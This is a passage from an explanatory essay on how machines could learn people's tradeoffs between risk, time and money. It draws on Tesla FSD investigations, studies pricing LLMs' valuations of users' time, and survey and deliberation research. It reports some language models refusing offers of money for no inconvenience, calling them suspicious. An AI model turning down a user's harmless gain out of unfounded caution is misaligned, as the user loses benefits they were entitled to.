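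So a system that infers λ from driving could recover each person's rate perfectly and still build a car that the person likes less than a more cautious one. The experiment was small and used a simulator, where no one could get hurt, so it doesn't show how large the difference would be on a real road. It also doesn't establish why the difference exists. Passengers may feel less in control than drivers and therefore make a separate tradeoff when being driven, or they may have wanted to drive cautiously all along without noticing that they weren't. Preferences also varied with the traffic situation, so a single scale from timid to bold wouldn't capture them.

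### Speed profiles on real roads

Tesla put a human driving habit into its self-driving software, which let cars roll through all-way stops at up to 5.6 miles per hour. The software did this only on slow roads and when it detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. In February 2022 Tesla recalled about 54,000 US cars because of the feature and removed it with a software update. The company said it knew of no crashes.

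Many drivers would recognize the habit, and it might pass a cost test under those conditions. If rolling through saves two seconds, worth about one cent, then at a λ of $8.4 million it is justified when the added risk of a death is below 1 in 760 million. Neither a driver nor an engineer could easily measure a risk that small. The law also requires a full stop regardless of traffic.

Tesla later gave drivers more choice over speed. SlashGear's *Tesla's 'Mad Max Mode' Has The Government's Attention* quotes the company's October 2025 release note, which describes the Mad Max profile as having "higher speeds and more frequent lane changes" than Hurry. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, asked Tesla for information about Mad Max. Carrier Management (2025) reports that the agency also said the human behind the wheel is fully responsible for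 obeying traffic laws.

Drivers can tell from a profile's name that one setting is bolder than another, but not how many more deaths per billion kilometers to expect from it. Choosing Mad Max therefore reveals a taste for speed but very little about λ. If Tesla treated that choice as informed consent to a particular level of risk, it would repeat the mistake of assuming that people know the odds.

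That same month, NHTSA (2025) opened an investigation into traffic violations in an estimated 2.9 million Teslas with FSD, the company's driver-assistance software. The agency had 58 reports, which included 14 crashes or fires and 23 injuries but no deaths. Most of the reports involved cars running red lights or steering into oncoming lanes. In six, a car entered an intersection on red and crashed into other vehicles, in at least some cases after first stopping completely.

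A violation does not always reflect a low λ. A car that stops at a red light and then drives on may have misread the signal. An observer has trouble telling whether a human driver held a false belief or placed a low value on safety, but software may leave a record. In a letter that December, NHTSA (2025) asked Tesla for a timeline of every crash. Each timeline was to start 30 seconds before the first violation and include the signals and signs the system perceived, whether it perceived them correctly, and what it planned to do. If a log shows that the system recognized a red light and planned to go anyway, misperception does not explain the violation. The reason may still be hard to find if the software has no explicit weight for risk.

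The letter also asked whether an attentive driver could have prevented each crash, and what warnings the system gives before it does something that may break the law. Those questions matter because Tesla relies on the driver to correct the car, and a driver can't overrule a tradeoff that the car makes in half a second without warning.

Fifty-eight reports can't show whether FSD breaks the law more or less often than people do. That comparison would require a count of miles driven, which NHTSA also requested. NHTSA (2026) gave Tesla more time, until February 23, 2026, for parts of its answer after the company said it still had 8,313 records to review by hand. The investigation was still open in March 2026, when Electrek counted it among three federal investigations of FSD.

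European evidence also shows a mix of choices and errors. *Tesla Full Self-Driving repeatedly exceeded speed limits* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports that when a Belgian road-safety group tried the software around Brussels, it exceeded the limit in most of the 30 km/h zones tested and attempted prohibited passes of cyclists. The group also found that the system often misreads speed limits.

A planner that counted deaths as the only harm, and had no separate rule about speed limits, would often break the limit in slow zones. With λ at $8.4 million and w at $20, 30 km/h is the best speed only if the risk of a death at that speed is about 20 per billion kilometers, two and a half times the US average for all driving. Many quiet streets with a 30 km/h limit are probably safer than that, so the planner's best speed there would be above the limit.

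Tesla's driverless taxis raise the issue. On October 9, 2026, NHTSA (2026) opened a file on a petition alleging that they speed in active school zones. The petition covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles and four incidents, none of them a crash. The evidence is thin, since the petitioner supplied three videos from social media. The agency has not found that the cars are defective. In *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*, Lambert (2026) calculates from the 120-day federal deadline that the agency has until about January 21, 2027, to decide whether to investigate.

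The Cybercab, one of the two models in the petition, has no steering wheel or pedals. Its passengers can't correct its speed, so the company alone sets it, and NHTSA's answer about Mad Max, that the human is responsible, doesn't help here. Federal agencies are also investigating Waymo, Tesla's larger rival, over taxis that failed to stop fully for school buses, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Faces Probe Over Claim of Robotaxis Speeding in School Zones* (2026).

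### Language models that choose for users

An AI assistant that books trips or manages a calendar also trades money against someone's time and comfort. Few of its choices affect anyone's risk of death, so it rarely has a use for λ. But it has to put a price on an hour of the user's time, which is w in the speed formula, and researchers have measured that price directly.

For *Cash or Comfort?*, they told six models that a user relied on them to make all decisions independently. The user had just arrived at an appointment and could get some money back by waiting. The model had to answer yes or no. The researchers repeated this for many sums and waiting times, then fitted a curve to find the payment at which the model accepted half the time. They did the same for walking to a different address, waiting for a food delivery while hungry, and taking a painful but harmless electric shock. The resulting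 prices, in euros, were:

| Model | 60-minute wait | 5 km walk | 60 minutes of hunger | Shock at 50% of pain tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.20 | 2.57 | 2.15 | 1.86 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.96 | 1.64 | 4.19 | 1.07 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1.82 | 4.03 | 5.93 | 1.33 |
| GPT-4o | 5.32 | 22.25 | 23.18 | 148.74 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 7.95 | 2.84 | under 0.10 | over 1,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.09 | 8.57 | 52.47 | 4.77 |

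Some of these tradeoffs are sensible. Walking five kilometers takes about an hour, and most of the models put roughly the same price on it as on an hour's wait. All but Mixtral required more money for waiting hungry than for waiting in a room with snacks. But Claude's price for an hour's wait was 55 times Gemini's, and Mixtral would accept less than ten cents to leave the user hungry for an hour but would refuse €1,000 for even a mild shock.

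The models also made choices that no tradeoff can explain. Each model turned down money offered for little or no inconvenience, such as €1,000 for waiting zero minutes, in at least one of the four situations. When asked why, they often said the offer was suspicious. People are wary of free money too, so this may be learned caution rather than a failure of arithmetic. Some models were also more likely to refuse exactly €10, €100 or €1,000 than slightly different sums, which is harder to defend.

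Small changes in wording affected the prices. When the appointment was with a doctor, Mixtral's price for an hour rose from €7.95 to €31.98. Llama's price was €0.96 in English and more than €1,000 in Chinese. In one case, an extra space in the prompt changed Gemini's answer from yes to no, even with the randomness in its output turned off.

These models are from 2024, and later ones may do better. When the researchers let the same models reason before answering, most of the refusals of free money disappeared. The prices still differed, with Mixtral's price for an hour falling to €0.55 while Claude's stayed above €10. The prompts didn't include the user's income, health or patience, so there was no correct answer, and the study had no human prices for comparison. It can show how much the default varies between models, but not which default is closest to what people want.

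Yan, Liu and Yin (2025), in *Valuing Time in Silicon*, did have a human comparison. They gave GPT-4o the survey from a study of American drivers published in 2001. Respondents rank 13 ways of making a trip from best to worst. The options differ in cost, travel time and whether there are trucks on the road. Each prompt described a traveler by income, sex, age, education and purpose of the trip. These descriptions and six sets of prices made 768 combinations, and the model answered each one 60 times.

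The analysis resembles inverse reinforcement learning. Yan and colleagues assume that each option has a value

value = β₁ × cost + β₂ × time + β₃ × trucks

and that the model picks its favorite according to the Boltzmann formula, then its favorite of the remaining 12, and so on. They find the β values that make the observed rankings most likely. The value of time is β₂/β₁. If one more minute lowers an option's value as much as 13 cents of extra cost does, an hour is worth $7.80.

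With the original survey's prices, GPT-4o valued time at an average of $7.92 an hour, within the range of human estimates, which run from $6.02 to $10.56 after adjusting for inflation. Like people, it valued time more on business trips than on leisure trips. Yan and colleagues conclude that the model closely resembles human travelers.

The resemblance is weaker when the prices change. For a woman in her twenties with a degree, earning $25 an hour and traveling on business, the regressions that Yan and colleagues report imply the following:

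| Average price of an hour saved in the survey | Value of an hour implied by GPT-4o's rankings |
|---|---|
| $6.60 | $8 |
| $9.70 | $11 |
| $19.40 | $20 |
| $29.10 | $28 |
| $38.80 | $34 |
| $48.50 | $43 |

The value of her time follows the prices almost one for one. Every price in the survey rises fivefold between the second row and the last. If GPT-4o had ignored the prices and ranked the options in the same order each time, its implied value of time would also have risen fivefold, and it rose almost fourfold. Yan and colleagues point out that human answers also drift toward the prices in a survey, so this could count as another similarity. But it means that the $7.92 depends as much on the survey as on the model.

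An assistant with this habit would be poor at choosing a car's speed. With λ at $8.4 million, the best speed is 79 km/h if an hour is worth $8 and 110 km/h if it is worth $43. The same passenger would face almost four times the risk per kilometer because the assistant had seen higher tolls.

### What models say and what they choose

An alternative to such measurements is to ask a model which principles it follows. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) compared models' answers to general questions with their choices in specific situations. They wrote 23 general questions, with ten paraphrases and several specific cases for each. One question is whether it is morally acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. In the matching cases, the model controls a car that will hit five pedestrians unless it swerves into one or two other people, depending on the case.

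They then measured the gap between how often a model endorsed a principle in general and how often it followed that principle in the concrete cases. A model that endorsed a principle 90 percent of the time and followed it 53 percent of the time would have a gap of 0.37. The average size of the gap was 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. On questions about risk, it was 0.47 for GPT-4.1 and 0.26 for Gemini.

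Not all of these differences are inconsistencies. A model that would sacrifice one person to save five, but not to save two, may have a steady threshold between the two cases. Another general question asks whether people put looks before money when choosing a partner, while the concrete cases ask the model to choose a partner as a named character. Someone can believe that most people put looks first and still choose differently.

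*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the gap between a model's stated and revealed rankings of values depends on the questions. The researchers got the stated rankings by having 24 models compare 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and protection, two at a time. They got the revealed rankings by having the models choose between two actions in 3,000 dilemmas where those values conflict. They then measured how well each model's two rankings agree, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

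When the models had to pick a side every time, agreement varied widely and was about 0.2 for the largest Llama 3.1. Letting the models answer "equal" or "depends" to the abstract questions raised Llama's agreement to about 0.7, apparently because weak opinions no longer counted. Allowing those answers in the dilemmas as well lowered agreement to zero or below for many models, because so many answers were neutral that too few choices remained to produce a good ranking.

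A model may score low in that last test because it has no firm ranking to act on, so a low score doesn't show that it acts against its principles. The forced version is closer to a car's situation, since a moving car always has some speed. An assistant deciding whether to accept a refund offer can also ask the user, and an answer of "depends" would be a good reason to ask.

Mahajan and colleagues also put each model's stated ranking into its instructions before the dilemmas. A few models then made choices more consistent with their rankings, but many others, including all the Claude models, became less consistent.

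### Whose tradeoff it is

These experiments each produce a number or a ranking for a model, but the result may not be the model's own preference. In *Cash or Comfort?*, the model was deciding for somebody else, so Gemini's price of €0.20 for waiting could be a guess about the user or a default that the model applies when it knows nothing about them. Yan and colleagues told GPT-4o that it was the traveler, so their figure describes how the model plays that role. Gu and colleagues asked some of their questions about the model's own opinions.

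Results from one setup may not hold in another. When the user in *Cash or Comfort?* described an offer with the same wait and the same money in the first person and asked for help, GPT-4o's price for an hour of waiting fell from €5.32 to €2.49, and Gemini's rose from €0.20 to €1.19.

A better test of whether an assistant applies the user's tradeoff is to vary the user and check whether the assistant's choices change to match. If a user says an hour is worth €30, the assistant should decline €20 for an hour's wait and accept €40. If another user says €5, it should accept both offers. An assistant that passes at every rate is using the user's tradeoff, regardless of what it would have done without instructions.

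The income results from GPT-4o are a rough version of this test. Raising the traveler's wage from $15 to $50 an hour raised the value of time from $6.74 to $8.77. If the value had grown in proportion to the wage, it would have reached about $22. Yan and colleagues report that human travelers respond considerably more to income than GPT-4o did. A model could have good reasons not to follow income exactly, since income is only a clue to what someone's time is worth. Still, most of the $8.77 came from the default rather than the traveler's wage.

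That default may come from the training text, from the people who rated the model's answers, or from the company's instructions. None of these experiments shows which, or whether the model wants anything. An engineer can measure and correct the default without knowing either. Users who never mention what their time is worth will get their assistant's default.

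## What surveys and written instructions add

A driver's record shows how fast the driver went, but not how risky the driver thought that speed was. A survey can state the risk in the question. A written instruction is even more direct, because the person tells the machine what to do. Both depend on people being able to put into words or numbers a tradeoff they may never have thought about.

### Two sample questions

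The economist Michael Jones-Lee used contingent valuation, which asks what people would pay for a particular reduction in risk, in a national survey for the UK Department of Transport in the early 1980s. One question, in paraphrase, went: "You are buying a car in which the driver has a 10-in-100,000 chance of being killed each year. How much extra would you pay for a safety feature that cuts the chance to 5 in 100,000?" According to Loomes and Sugden (2022), in *Michael Jones-Lee and the value of statistical life, health and safety*, the answers implied a VSL of £1.21 million once the researchers had trimmed the extremes. That corresponds to an average payment of about £60:

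£60.50 ÷ (5/100,000) = £1.21 million

A choice experiment asks people to pick between complete options instead of naming a price. Suppose two coaches run between the same cities. Coach A costs £20 and carries a 4-in-a-million risk of death, while coach B costs £23 and carries a 1-in-a-million risk. Someone who picks B is paying £3 to avoid a 3-in-a-million risk, so their VSL is at least £1 million, and someone who picks A has a VSL of at most £1 million. To turn these bounds into an estimate, the researcher varies the fares and risks over many questions and fits the same kind of equation that gave GPT-4o's value of time, with risk in place of travel time. The VSL is then the weight on risk divided by the weight on the fare. If the coaches also differ in journey time, the same answers give the value of an hour, so one survey could supply both numbers needed to calculate a car's best speed.

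### What a survey can ask about

Jones-Lee argued that surveys give the researcher more control, because every respondent can hear the same odds. Stating the risk helps to distinguish a false belief about it from a low λ, just as a car's message telling the driver the true risk of speeding does.

Surveys also reach people who make few choices that an economist could use. Hammitt, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *Valuing mortality risk in China*, interviewed random samples of adults in Chengdu in 2005 and 2016. In 2016, 18 percent of respondents had no income, so a wage study would have missed them. The interviewers chose homes from a map grid rather than a register, which let them include migrants without local residence permits.

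Wages and purchases mostly show what people will pay for their own safety, but researchers can use surveys to ask what they would pay for other people's. The British survey included questions about higher local taxes and about a car safety feature that would protect passengers as well as the driver. Answers to such questions could be the most useful of all for a machine whose speed affects other people, but the results were discouraging. Forty-seven percent of respondents offered the same amount whether or not the feature protected passengers, and 14 percent offered less when it did. The median value of halving a passenger's risk was therefore zero. It's hard to believe that most drivers would pay nothing to protect their passengers, who are often family, so the question probably failed to measure what they cared about.

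### Whether people pay more for more safety

Survey answers are sensitive to scope if people will pay more for a larger reduction in risk. Under standard theory, the payment for a small reduction should be almost proportional to its size. Jones-Lee's survey also described a weaker safety feature, which cut the driver's risk from 10 to 8 in 100,000. The stronger feature cut it from 10 to 5, a reduction two and a half times as large, so it should be worth about two and a half times as much. But 47 percent of respondents gave the same answer for both features, including 13 percent who would pay nothing for either, and another 11 percent would pay more for the weaker one. Answers about the weaker feature implied a VSL of £2.21 million, over 80 percent higher than the £1.21 million implied by the same people's answers about the stronger one.

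Some of the trouble comes from how people compare the numbers. Another question asked whether people would rather cut one risk of death from 2 to 1 in 100,000 or another from 20 to 15 in 100,000. The second cut is five times as large, but only 48 percent correctly chose it. Perhaps the others noticed that the first would halve the risk, while the second would lower it by only a quarter.

Hammitt and colleagues summarize how later surveys did. In 11 of 14 studies, people offered significantly more for larger reductions, but never in anything close to proportion. A review of about 850 estimates found that a 1 percent larger reduction raised the payment by only 0.17 to 0.75 percent. If that percentage is e and r is the size of the reduction, then

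payment = k × rᵉ, and so VSL = k × rᵉ⁻¹

where k is a constant. With e at 0.5, asking about a risk reduction 100 times smaller makes the VSL ten times larger. This is awkward for anyone who wants to take λ from a survey. The Chengdu interviewers asked about reductions of 3 and 5 in 10,000, while a car's decisions often involve less than 1 in a million. Under standard theory the difference in size shouldn't matter, but in the answers people actually give, it matters a great deal.

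Pictures help survey respondents take the size of a risk reduction into account. In one experiment that Hammitt and colleagues cite, some people saw the risk as colored dots or on a ladder comparing it with other causes of death. Their answers rose appropriately with the risk reduction, while those of a control group without pictures did not. The OECD now counts visual aids as a sign of quality in a survey, along with a clear statement of the starting risk and a test of scope sensitivity.

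As another remedy, Hammitt and colleagues left out people whose answers made no economic sense. Interviewers asked respondents whether they would accept, at a certain price, a painless treatment that would lower their risk of dying that year. They raised the price after a yes, lowered it after a no, and offered the treatment free to anyone who refused twice. In 2016 nearly half the sample turned down at least one free treatment, perhaps because they didn't believe in it. Only 42 percent passed both this test and a test of whether their answers were roughly proportional to the risk. Among those people, e was 0.75 and the VSL was $580,900, compared with 0.44 and $177,600 in the full sample.

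Part of the improvement in e comes from the filter itself, which keeps people who gave the same answer at prices proportional to the risks. The higher VSL may still be closer to what an informed person would pay, but it comes from a minority of the city, and the people the filter excludes face the same risks.

### Imaginary payments

Jones-Lee acknowledged that people may not know how they would act if an unfamiliar scenario were real. They may also skew their answers if they know how the researcher will use them. Respondents who say they would pay £500 for a safety feature don't actually have to pay it, so they may overstate the amount. This hypothetical bias could make the VSL too high.

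Experiments with money suggest that imaginary stakes can also make people look less cautious than they are. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) describes a test by the economists Charles Holt and Susan Laury. Subjects chose ten times between a safer lottery, which paid $2.00 or $1.60, and a riskier one, which paid $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher prize rose from 10 percent in the first choice to 100 percent in the last. Someone who cared only about the average payment would take the safer lottery four times and then switch, while a cautious person would switch later. Subjects were more cautious when they played for real money. Raising the stakes made them more cautious still, but only when the money was real.

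If danger worked the same way, surveys would underestimate how much people want safety. Experimenters can pay out a lottery, but they can't ethically put subjects at risk of death, so they can't test the value of a statistical life as directly. The two biases could also partly cancel each other out.

### A 25-fold rise in eleven years

If surveys measured a stable tradeoff, repeating one should give a similar answer after allowing for income. In Chengdu it did not:

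| | 2005 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| VSL, people who would pay something | $21,500 | $550,400 |
| VSL, all respondents | $9,100 | $177,600 |
| Median yearly income, people who would pay something | 10,100 yuan | 36,500 yuan |
| First price offered | 5 to 100 yuan | 300 to 5,000 yuan |

Among people who would pay something, the value of a statistical life (VSL) rose 25-fold while income rose less than fourfold. Hammitt and colleagues calculate that if real income explained the whole increase, the income elasticity would be 3.0, nearly three times the OECD's estimate across countries. They cite elasticities of 2 to 3 from wages in Taiwan when it was also growing fast, so a steep rise is possible. But within each of the Chengdu surveys, richer people were not willing to pay noticeably more than poorer ones.

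The higher opening prices in 2016 probably explain some of the increase. The lowest was three times the highest in 2005, and a respondent who doesn't know what such a treatment should cost may take the first price as a hint. Respondents did pay attention to price, since 51 percent accepted the larger risk reduction at 500 yuan in 2016 and only 16 percent did at 5,000. Still, the surveys can't show how much of the increase came from the city's new wealth and how much from the questionnaire.

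The 2005 figure may be an outlier. *Building a Set of Internationally Comparable Value of Statistical Life Studies* describes a survey in Shanghai, Jiujiang and Nanning that put the VSL at about 1.47 million yuan in 2009 prices. That is roughly ten times Chengdu's 2005 value of 150,000 yuan, though the cities and the question format were different. Chengdu is also an extreme case. The OECD cites a cancer-risk survey that researchers repeated unchanged after five years, and the VSL rose by 41 percent. The OECD considers the evidence on stability over time limited. A machine that relied on an old survey could be using a λ that is badly out of date or was wrong from the start.

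### Selection among published surveys

Masterman and Viscusi (2020), in *Publication Selection Biases in Stated Preference Estimates*, find that publication selection accounts for about 90 percent of the mean published VSL from surveys. A cut of that size would reduce the OECD's survey mean from $5.1 million to about $0.5 million. The bias is greatest among the largest estimates. They suggest that researchers in rich countries may anchor on the high US values and so doubt results far below them. They find no group of survey estimates free of the bias, and recommend instead starting from US wage studies that use the census of workplace deaths and adjusting for income.

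The 90 percent may overstate how much researchers and journals have hidden. The usual test for selection checks whether less precise studies have higher estimates, and scope insensitivity can create that pattern without any selection. Suppose people will pay £50, give or take £5, for any safety feature. A survey about a 5-in-100,000 risk reduction will then produce a VSL of £1 million, give or take £100,000, while one about a 1-in-100,000 reduction will produce £5 million, give or take £500,000. The higher estimate is also less precise, even if every result is published. This would not help someone who needs a value for λ, because the £5 million would still depend mostly on the size of the reduction in the question.

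### Preferences formed while answering

Jones-Lee believed that people have fairly consistent preferences about risk, which a good enough survey would bring out. The British results challenged that belief. Answers to a question about preventing 100 deaths a year implied a value of a statistical life of £7.35 million for transport, more than 25 times the £280,000 implied by answers to a question about local taxes in the same survey. When interviewers returned about a month later, many people's answers had changed considerably, though in no particular direction.

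Random changes like these can cancel out in a large sample, as Jones-Lee and colleagues hoped. The effect of the question's format does not cancel, because it pushes everyone the same way. In a later survey about road injuries, people's payments implied that preventing six injuries with full recovery in three to four months was worth more than preventing one death. The researchers also tried a different kind of question, the standard gamble, which involves no money. It asks what risk of death a patient would accept in a treatment that could restore normal health at once. If normal health counts as 1, death counts as 0, and the patient would accept a risk of up to 2 percent, then

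value of living with the injury = 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 0 = 0.98

On average, preventing the mild injury was worth 2 percent as much as preventing a death, compared with 18 percent when people answered in money.

The standard gamble seemed more sensible, so the team used it to build a value of a statistical life (VSL). They first asked what people would pay to be cured of an injury, then used gambles to compare that injury with death. But adding an intermediate step through a milder injury gave an average VSL more than six times as high as the direct method. The team settled on about £1 million from the direct method, close to the £902,500 the government was already using.

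One explanation is that most people have no price for a small risk of death until an interviewer asks for one. They then build an answer from whatever comes to mind, such as what car accessories usually cost or what seems a fair rise in taxes. Loomes and Sugden, who worked alongside Jones-Lee, have come to doubt that the consistent preferences economists look for exist at all. Jones-Lee compared some of the inconsistencies found in laboratories to optical illusions, which fool people whose eyesight is otherwise good. That defense is more convincing for contrived lotteries than for an ordinary question about a safer car. Jones-Lee's ideal was to let panels learn about the risks and discuss them before answering.

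The British survey was still useful. Jones-Lee concluded that the VSL for transport was at least £600,000 in 1987 prices and probably well over £1 million. Even the lowest plausible figure was well above what the Department of Transport had been using, and the department raised its value to £500,000. Similarly, a survey too noisy to determine λ can still show that a machine's λ is too low.

### Choices against written instructions

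People who use AI agents are more likely to write an instruction than to fill in a valuation survey. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, tested whether an AI learns more about a person's attitude to risk from such an instruction or from the person's choices. They recruited American adults online and kept 267 of them for the analysis, after leaving out people who had written uninformative instructions or pasted in text. The experiment went as follows:

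1. Each subject chose between two lotteries 13 times, with the odds, the average payment and other statistics on the screen.
2. The subject wrote instructions for an AI that would make similar choices on their behalf. They had to spend at least a minute on this and could look back at their choices.
3. The subject decided whether the AI should receive the choices or the instructions.
4. The subject made 13 new choices, without knowing that the researchers would use them to grade the AI.

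Ellis and Huang then had Claude Opus 4.5 predict each subject's new choices from different kinds of information:

| What the AI received | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the subject | 65% |
| Two easy choices | 68% |
| The subject's instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from the subject's choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

The difference between choices and instructions is statistically solid but small. Most of the accuracy comes from similarities between people, since the AI got 65 percent right without knowing anything about the person. The 13 choices added nine points, and the instructions added six. Two choices from the harder pairs were enough to match the instructions. A standard economic model fitted to the 13 choices did about as well as the AI, at 75 percent.

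Written instructions can carry nearly as much information as choices, as those written by Claude show, but people found them hard to write. People's instructions averaged 239 characters, while Claude's averaged 1,546. The difficulty was greatest for people whose choices broke the standard rules of rational choice. For example, someone might prefer a sure prize to an 80 percent chance of a larger one, but prefer a 20 percent chance of the larger prize to a 25 percent chance of the smaller. The second pair is the first with both chances divided by four, so under standard theory the preference should stay the same. A person who reverses it would need to write something like "take the sure thing if there is one, and otherwise go for the bigger prize". Each such reversal lowered the accuracy of the instructions by 4.1 percentage points and that of the choices by 2.6. Among subjects with no reversals,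 the accuracy of instructions and choices did not differ significantly.

Choices were the better guide for 46 percent of subjects and instructions for 28 percent, with a tie for the rest. Leaving out the ties, only 56 percent had picked the better source for their AI, which is not significantly different from guessing. Most subjects followed their expectations, with 82 percent picking the source they expected to do at least as well as the other, but those expectations were often wrong. Subjects who picked their instructions thought these would predict better, when on average they predicted worse. Those who picked their choices were right on average that these would predict better, but greatly overestimated the advantage. Subjects had little to go on, because they had to decide before the AI had made any choices for them, and a gap of three percentage points is less than half a question in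 13. People may also overrate their own instructions because they know what they meant by them.

A rerun with GPT-5.4 gave similar results, except when a subject's choices and instructions pointed to different lotteries. In those cases, Claude followed the instructions 67 percent of the time and GPT-5.4 only 49 percent. The same user could therefore get different decisions depending on which company's model they used.

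The experiment scores an AI on how well it predicts people's choices, even when those choices are bad. If a subject writes "always take the higher average payment", then gets tired and picks a lottery with a lower one, an AI that predicts the lapse scores higher than one that follows the instruction. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that a person's true preferences may be unclear when words and actions differ, for instance because of impatience or a wish to look good.

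Their subjects also knew the exact odds, which drivers almost never do, so the 13 choices resemble a choice experiment with real payments more than a log of someone's driving. The result is a reason to let people choose between described options instead of asking them to describe their own attitude, but it doesn't show that a driving log is better than a survey. The stakes were only money. Subjects earned $12 on average, including a fixed $5, and no one could get hurt. People might find it easier or harder to write about danger than about lotteries.

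### Which measures of risk attitude hold up

Clatterbuck and colleagues compare three sources that an AI agent could learn from. They judge each by its validity (whether it measures a person's attitude to risk and not something else) and reliability (whether it gives consistent results).

They rate records of actual behavior highest, at least where the records are good and the AI will make the same kind of decision. A trading app, for example, logs what an investor bought and which other shares were available that day. People's recall of their past behavior is less accurate, because they forget the alternatives, remember unusual events best and like to look good.

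In a German survey of about 22,000 people, asking how willing they were to take risks gave a fairly reliable measure of their overall attitude to risk, and the answers helped predict what people did in experiments with real money. Attitudes to risk in different areas, such as driving, health and money, had correlations of around 0.5. One common factor explained about 60 percent of the variation, so someone who takes risks when driving can still be careful with savings.

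Hypothetical choices come last, and Clatterbuck and colleagues advise against relying on them. Besides the gap between real and imaginary stakes, they cite a review by Holt and Laury which found that different methods disagree even about which people are the most cautious. An AI travel agent might ask a user to choose between these two trips:

- a 40 percent chance of taking 14 hours and a 60 percent chance of taking 16
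- a 40 percent chance of taking 8 hours and a 60 percent chance of taking 20

Both trips average 15.2 hours, so someone who picks the one that takes either 14 or 16 hours seems to dislike uncertainty. But the same person might give a different impression if the question were about price, or about losing time instead of saving it.

Ellis and Huang's results only partly fit this ranking. Choices performed better than words, but they were choices between artificial lotteries, the kind of evidence that Clatterbuck and colleagues trust least. The choices may have performed better because real money depended on them, which would not normally be true of the few questions an app asks its users during setup.

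Clatterbuck and colleagues expect written instructions to work when users know what they want and can say it, but warn that language models tend to apply an instruction too broadly. For example, someone who tells an assistant to be careful with their savings may not want it to accept a five-hour layover on every trip to get a lower fare.

The general question about willingness to take risks is quick and fairly reliable, but it doesn't produce a λ. A driver who answers 3 out of 10 is probably more cautious than one who answers 7, and a car could reasonably drive more slowly for the first. How much more slowly depends on a rate in dollars per death, which has to come from wage studies, purchases and surveys, and these disagree. The ranking also favors measures that predict what people do, but Clatterbuck and colleagues leave open whether an agent should behave as its user would or as the user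 thinks it should. The two conflict when a driver speeds every day but asks the car not to.

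## What deliberation adds

A driver who speeds every day but asks the car not to speed may never have compared the habit with the request. Deliberation lets people make such comparisons, and perhaps change their minds, before anyone records their preferences. People can deliberate alone, by considering the combined effect of their choices and revising those choices, or a selected group can hear evidence, discuss it and recommend a rule for everyone.

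### Alone and in groups

The person in the earlier example accepts a 1-in-a-million risk of death to save $2 of time on the road but refuses $500 for a 1-in-10,000 risk at work. If they speed on 500 trips a year, an app could show them that they save $1,000 of time and take on a 1-in-2,000 risk of death. That is five times the risk they refused at work, for twice the money. They might decide to slow down, or to accept the next such job offer. Or they might keep both choices because they still feel in control behind the wheel. Their answer would help the car distinguish a mistake from a separate tradeoff for driving, which the driving record alone can't do. But it would cover only the risk to the driver, not to pedestrians.

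In public deliberation, organizers give participants written material or access to experts and try to make sure they hear every side. They ask participants to decide on behalf of society as well as speak for themselves, as *Effectiveness of Public Deliberation Methods for Gathering Input Healthcare* (2015) explains. *Assessing the Quality of Community Jury Deliberations* describes how this worked in three British juries held in 2023 on cancer prevention and early diagnosis. Jurors watched recorded talks by experts, questioned them by video, discussed the subject with two researchers, and then discussed it on their own. The process took up to eight hours.

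Deliberation can produce a verdict, a ranking, a principle or a number. In *Involving a Citizens' Jury in Decisions on Individual Screening for Prostate Cancer* (Mosconi, Colombo and colleagues, 2016), 15 Italian jurors received a booklet and spent two days with experts, then decided whether the national health service should discourage a common blood test for prostate cancer. All but three said it should. In *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (II)* (Morgan, DeKay and colleagues, 2001), 218 risk managers ranked the risks to students at a fictitious middle school, both alone and in groups. In *Impact of discussion on preferences elicited in a group setting*, a panel of 15, who did not have to agree, met five times over six months to assign numbers to health states using the standard gamble.

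A car's designers could use any of these. A verdict could forbid rolling through stop signs, and a ranking could put injuries to pedestrians above injuries to passengers, but neither would give the designers a value for λ.

### British discussion groups on transport safety

In 1994 British Rail began using two values for preventing a death. For accidents that passengers could largely control, it used the government's figure for roads, about £715,000. Where passengers had little control or many people could be hurt at once, it used £2 million, a multiple of the road figure based on the judgment of experienced safety officials. *The development of road and rail transport safety valuation* (Jones-Lee and Spackman, 2013) describes how the public responded when researchers asked them.

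London Underground began studying safety spending after a fire killed 31 people at King's Cross station in 1987. In 1994 it convened 30 groups of six to eight people who used both the Underground and cars. Participants discussed control, responsibility and blame together but answered the main questions individually. Twenty percent agreed that 25 to 30 deaths in one accident are worse than the same number in separate accidents, and 67 percent disagreed.

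In the discussions, many participants explained that they doubted money could prevent large accidents, whose causes are hard to predict. An analyst who saw only their answers could have concluded that they cared no more about large accidents than small ones, when the answers partly reflected this doubt. Inverse reinforcement learning has the same difficulty separating beliefs from values, but here participants could say which lay behind their answers.

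The researchers asked people to compare two schemes that would prevent equal numbers of deaths, one on the Underground and the other on the roads. Anyone who preferred one scheme then said how many deaths the other would have to prevent to be just as good. Someone who considered preventing 25 Underground deaths as good as preventing 50 road deaths gave a ratio of 2. The average ratio was 1.51, which seemed to support spending more on the Underground.

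Averaging the ratios was misleading. Suppose half of a group values preventing an Underground death twice as much as preventing a road death, and the other half does the opposite. The average Underground-to-road ratio is 1.25 (the mean of 2 and 0.5), so the group appears to favor the Underground. But the average road-to-Underground ratio is also 1.25, so the group appears to favor roads. The researchers later switched to scoring each person's more valued option as 1 and the other as a fraction. In this example, both options average 0.75, for a ratio of 1. With the real answers, the new method lowered the ratio from 1.51 to 1.16, which Jones-Lee and Spackman treat as effectively equal.

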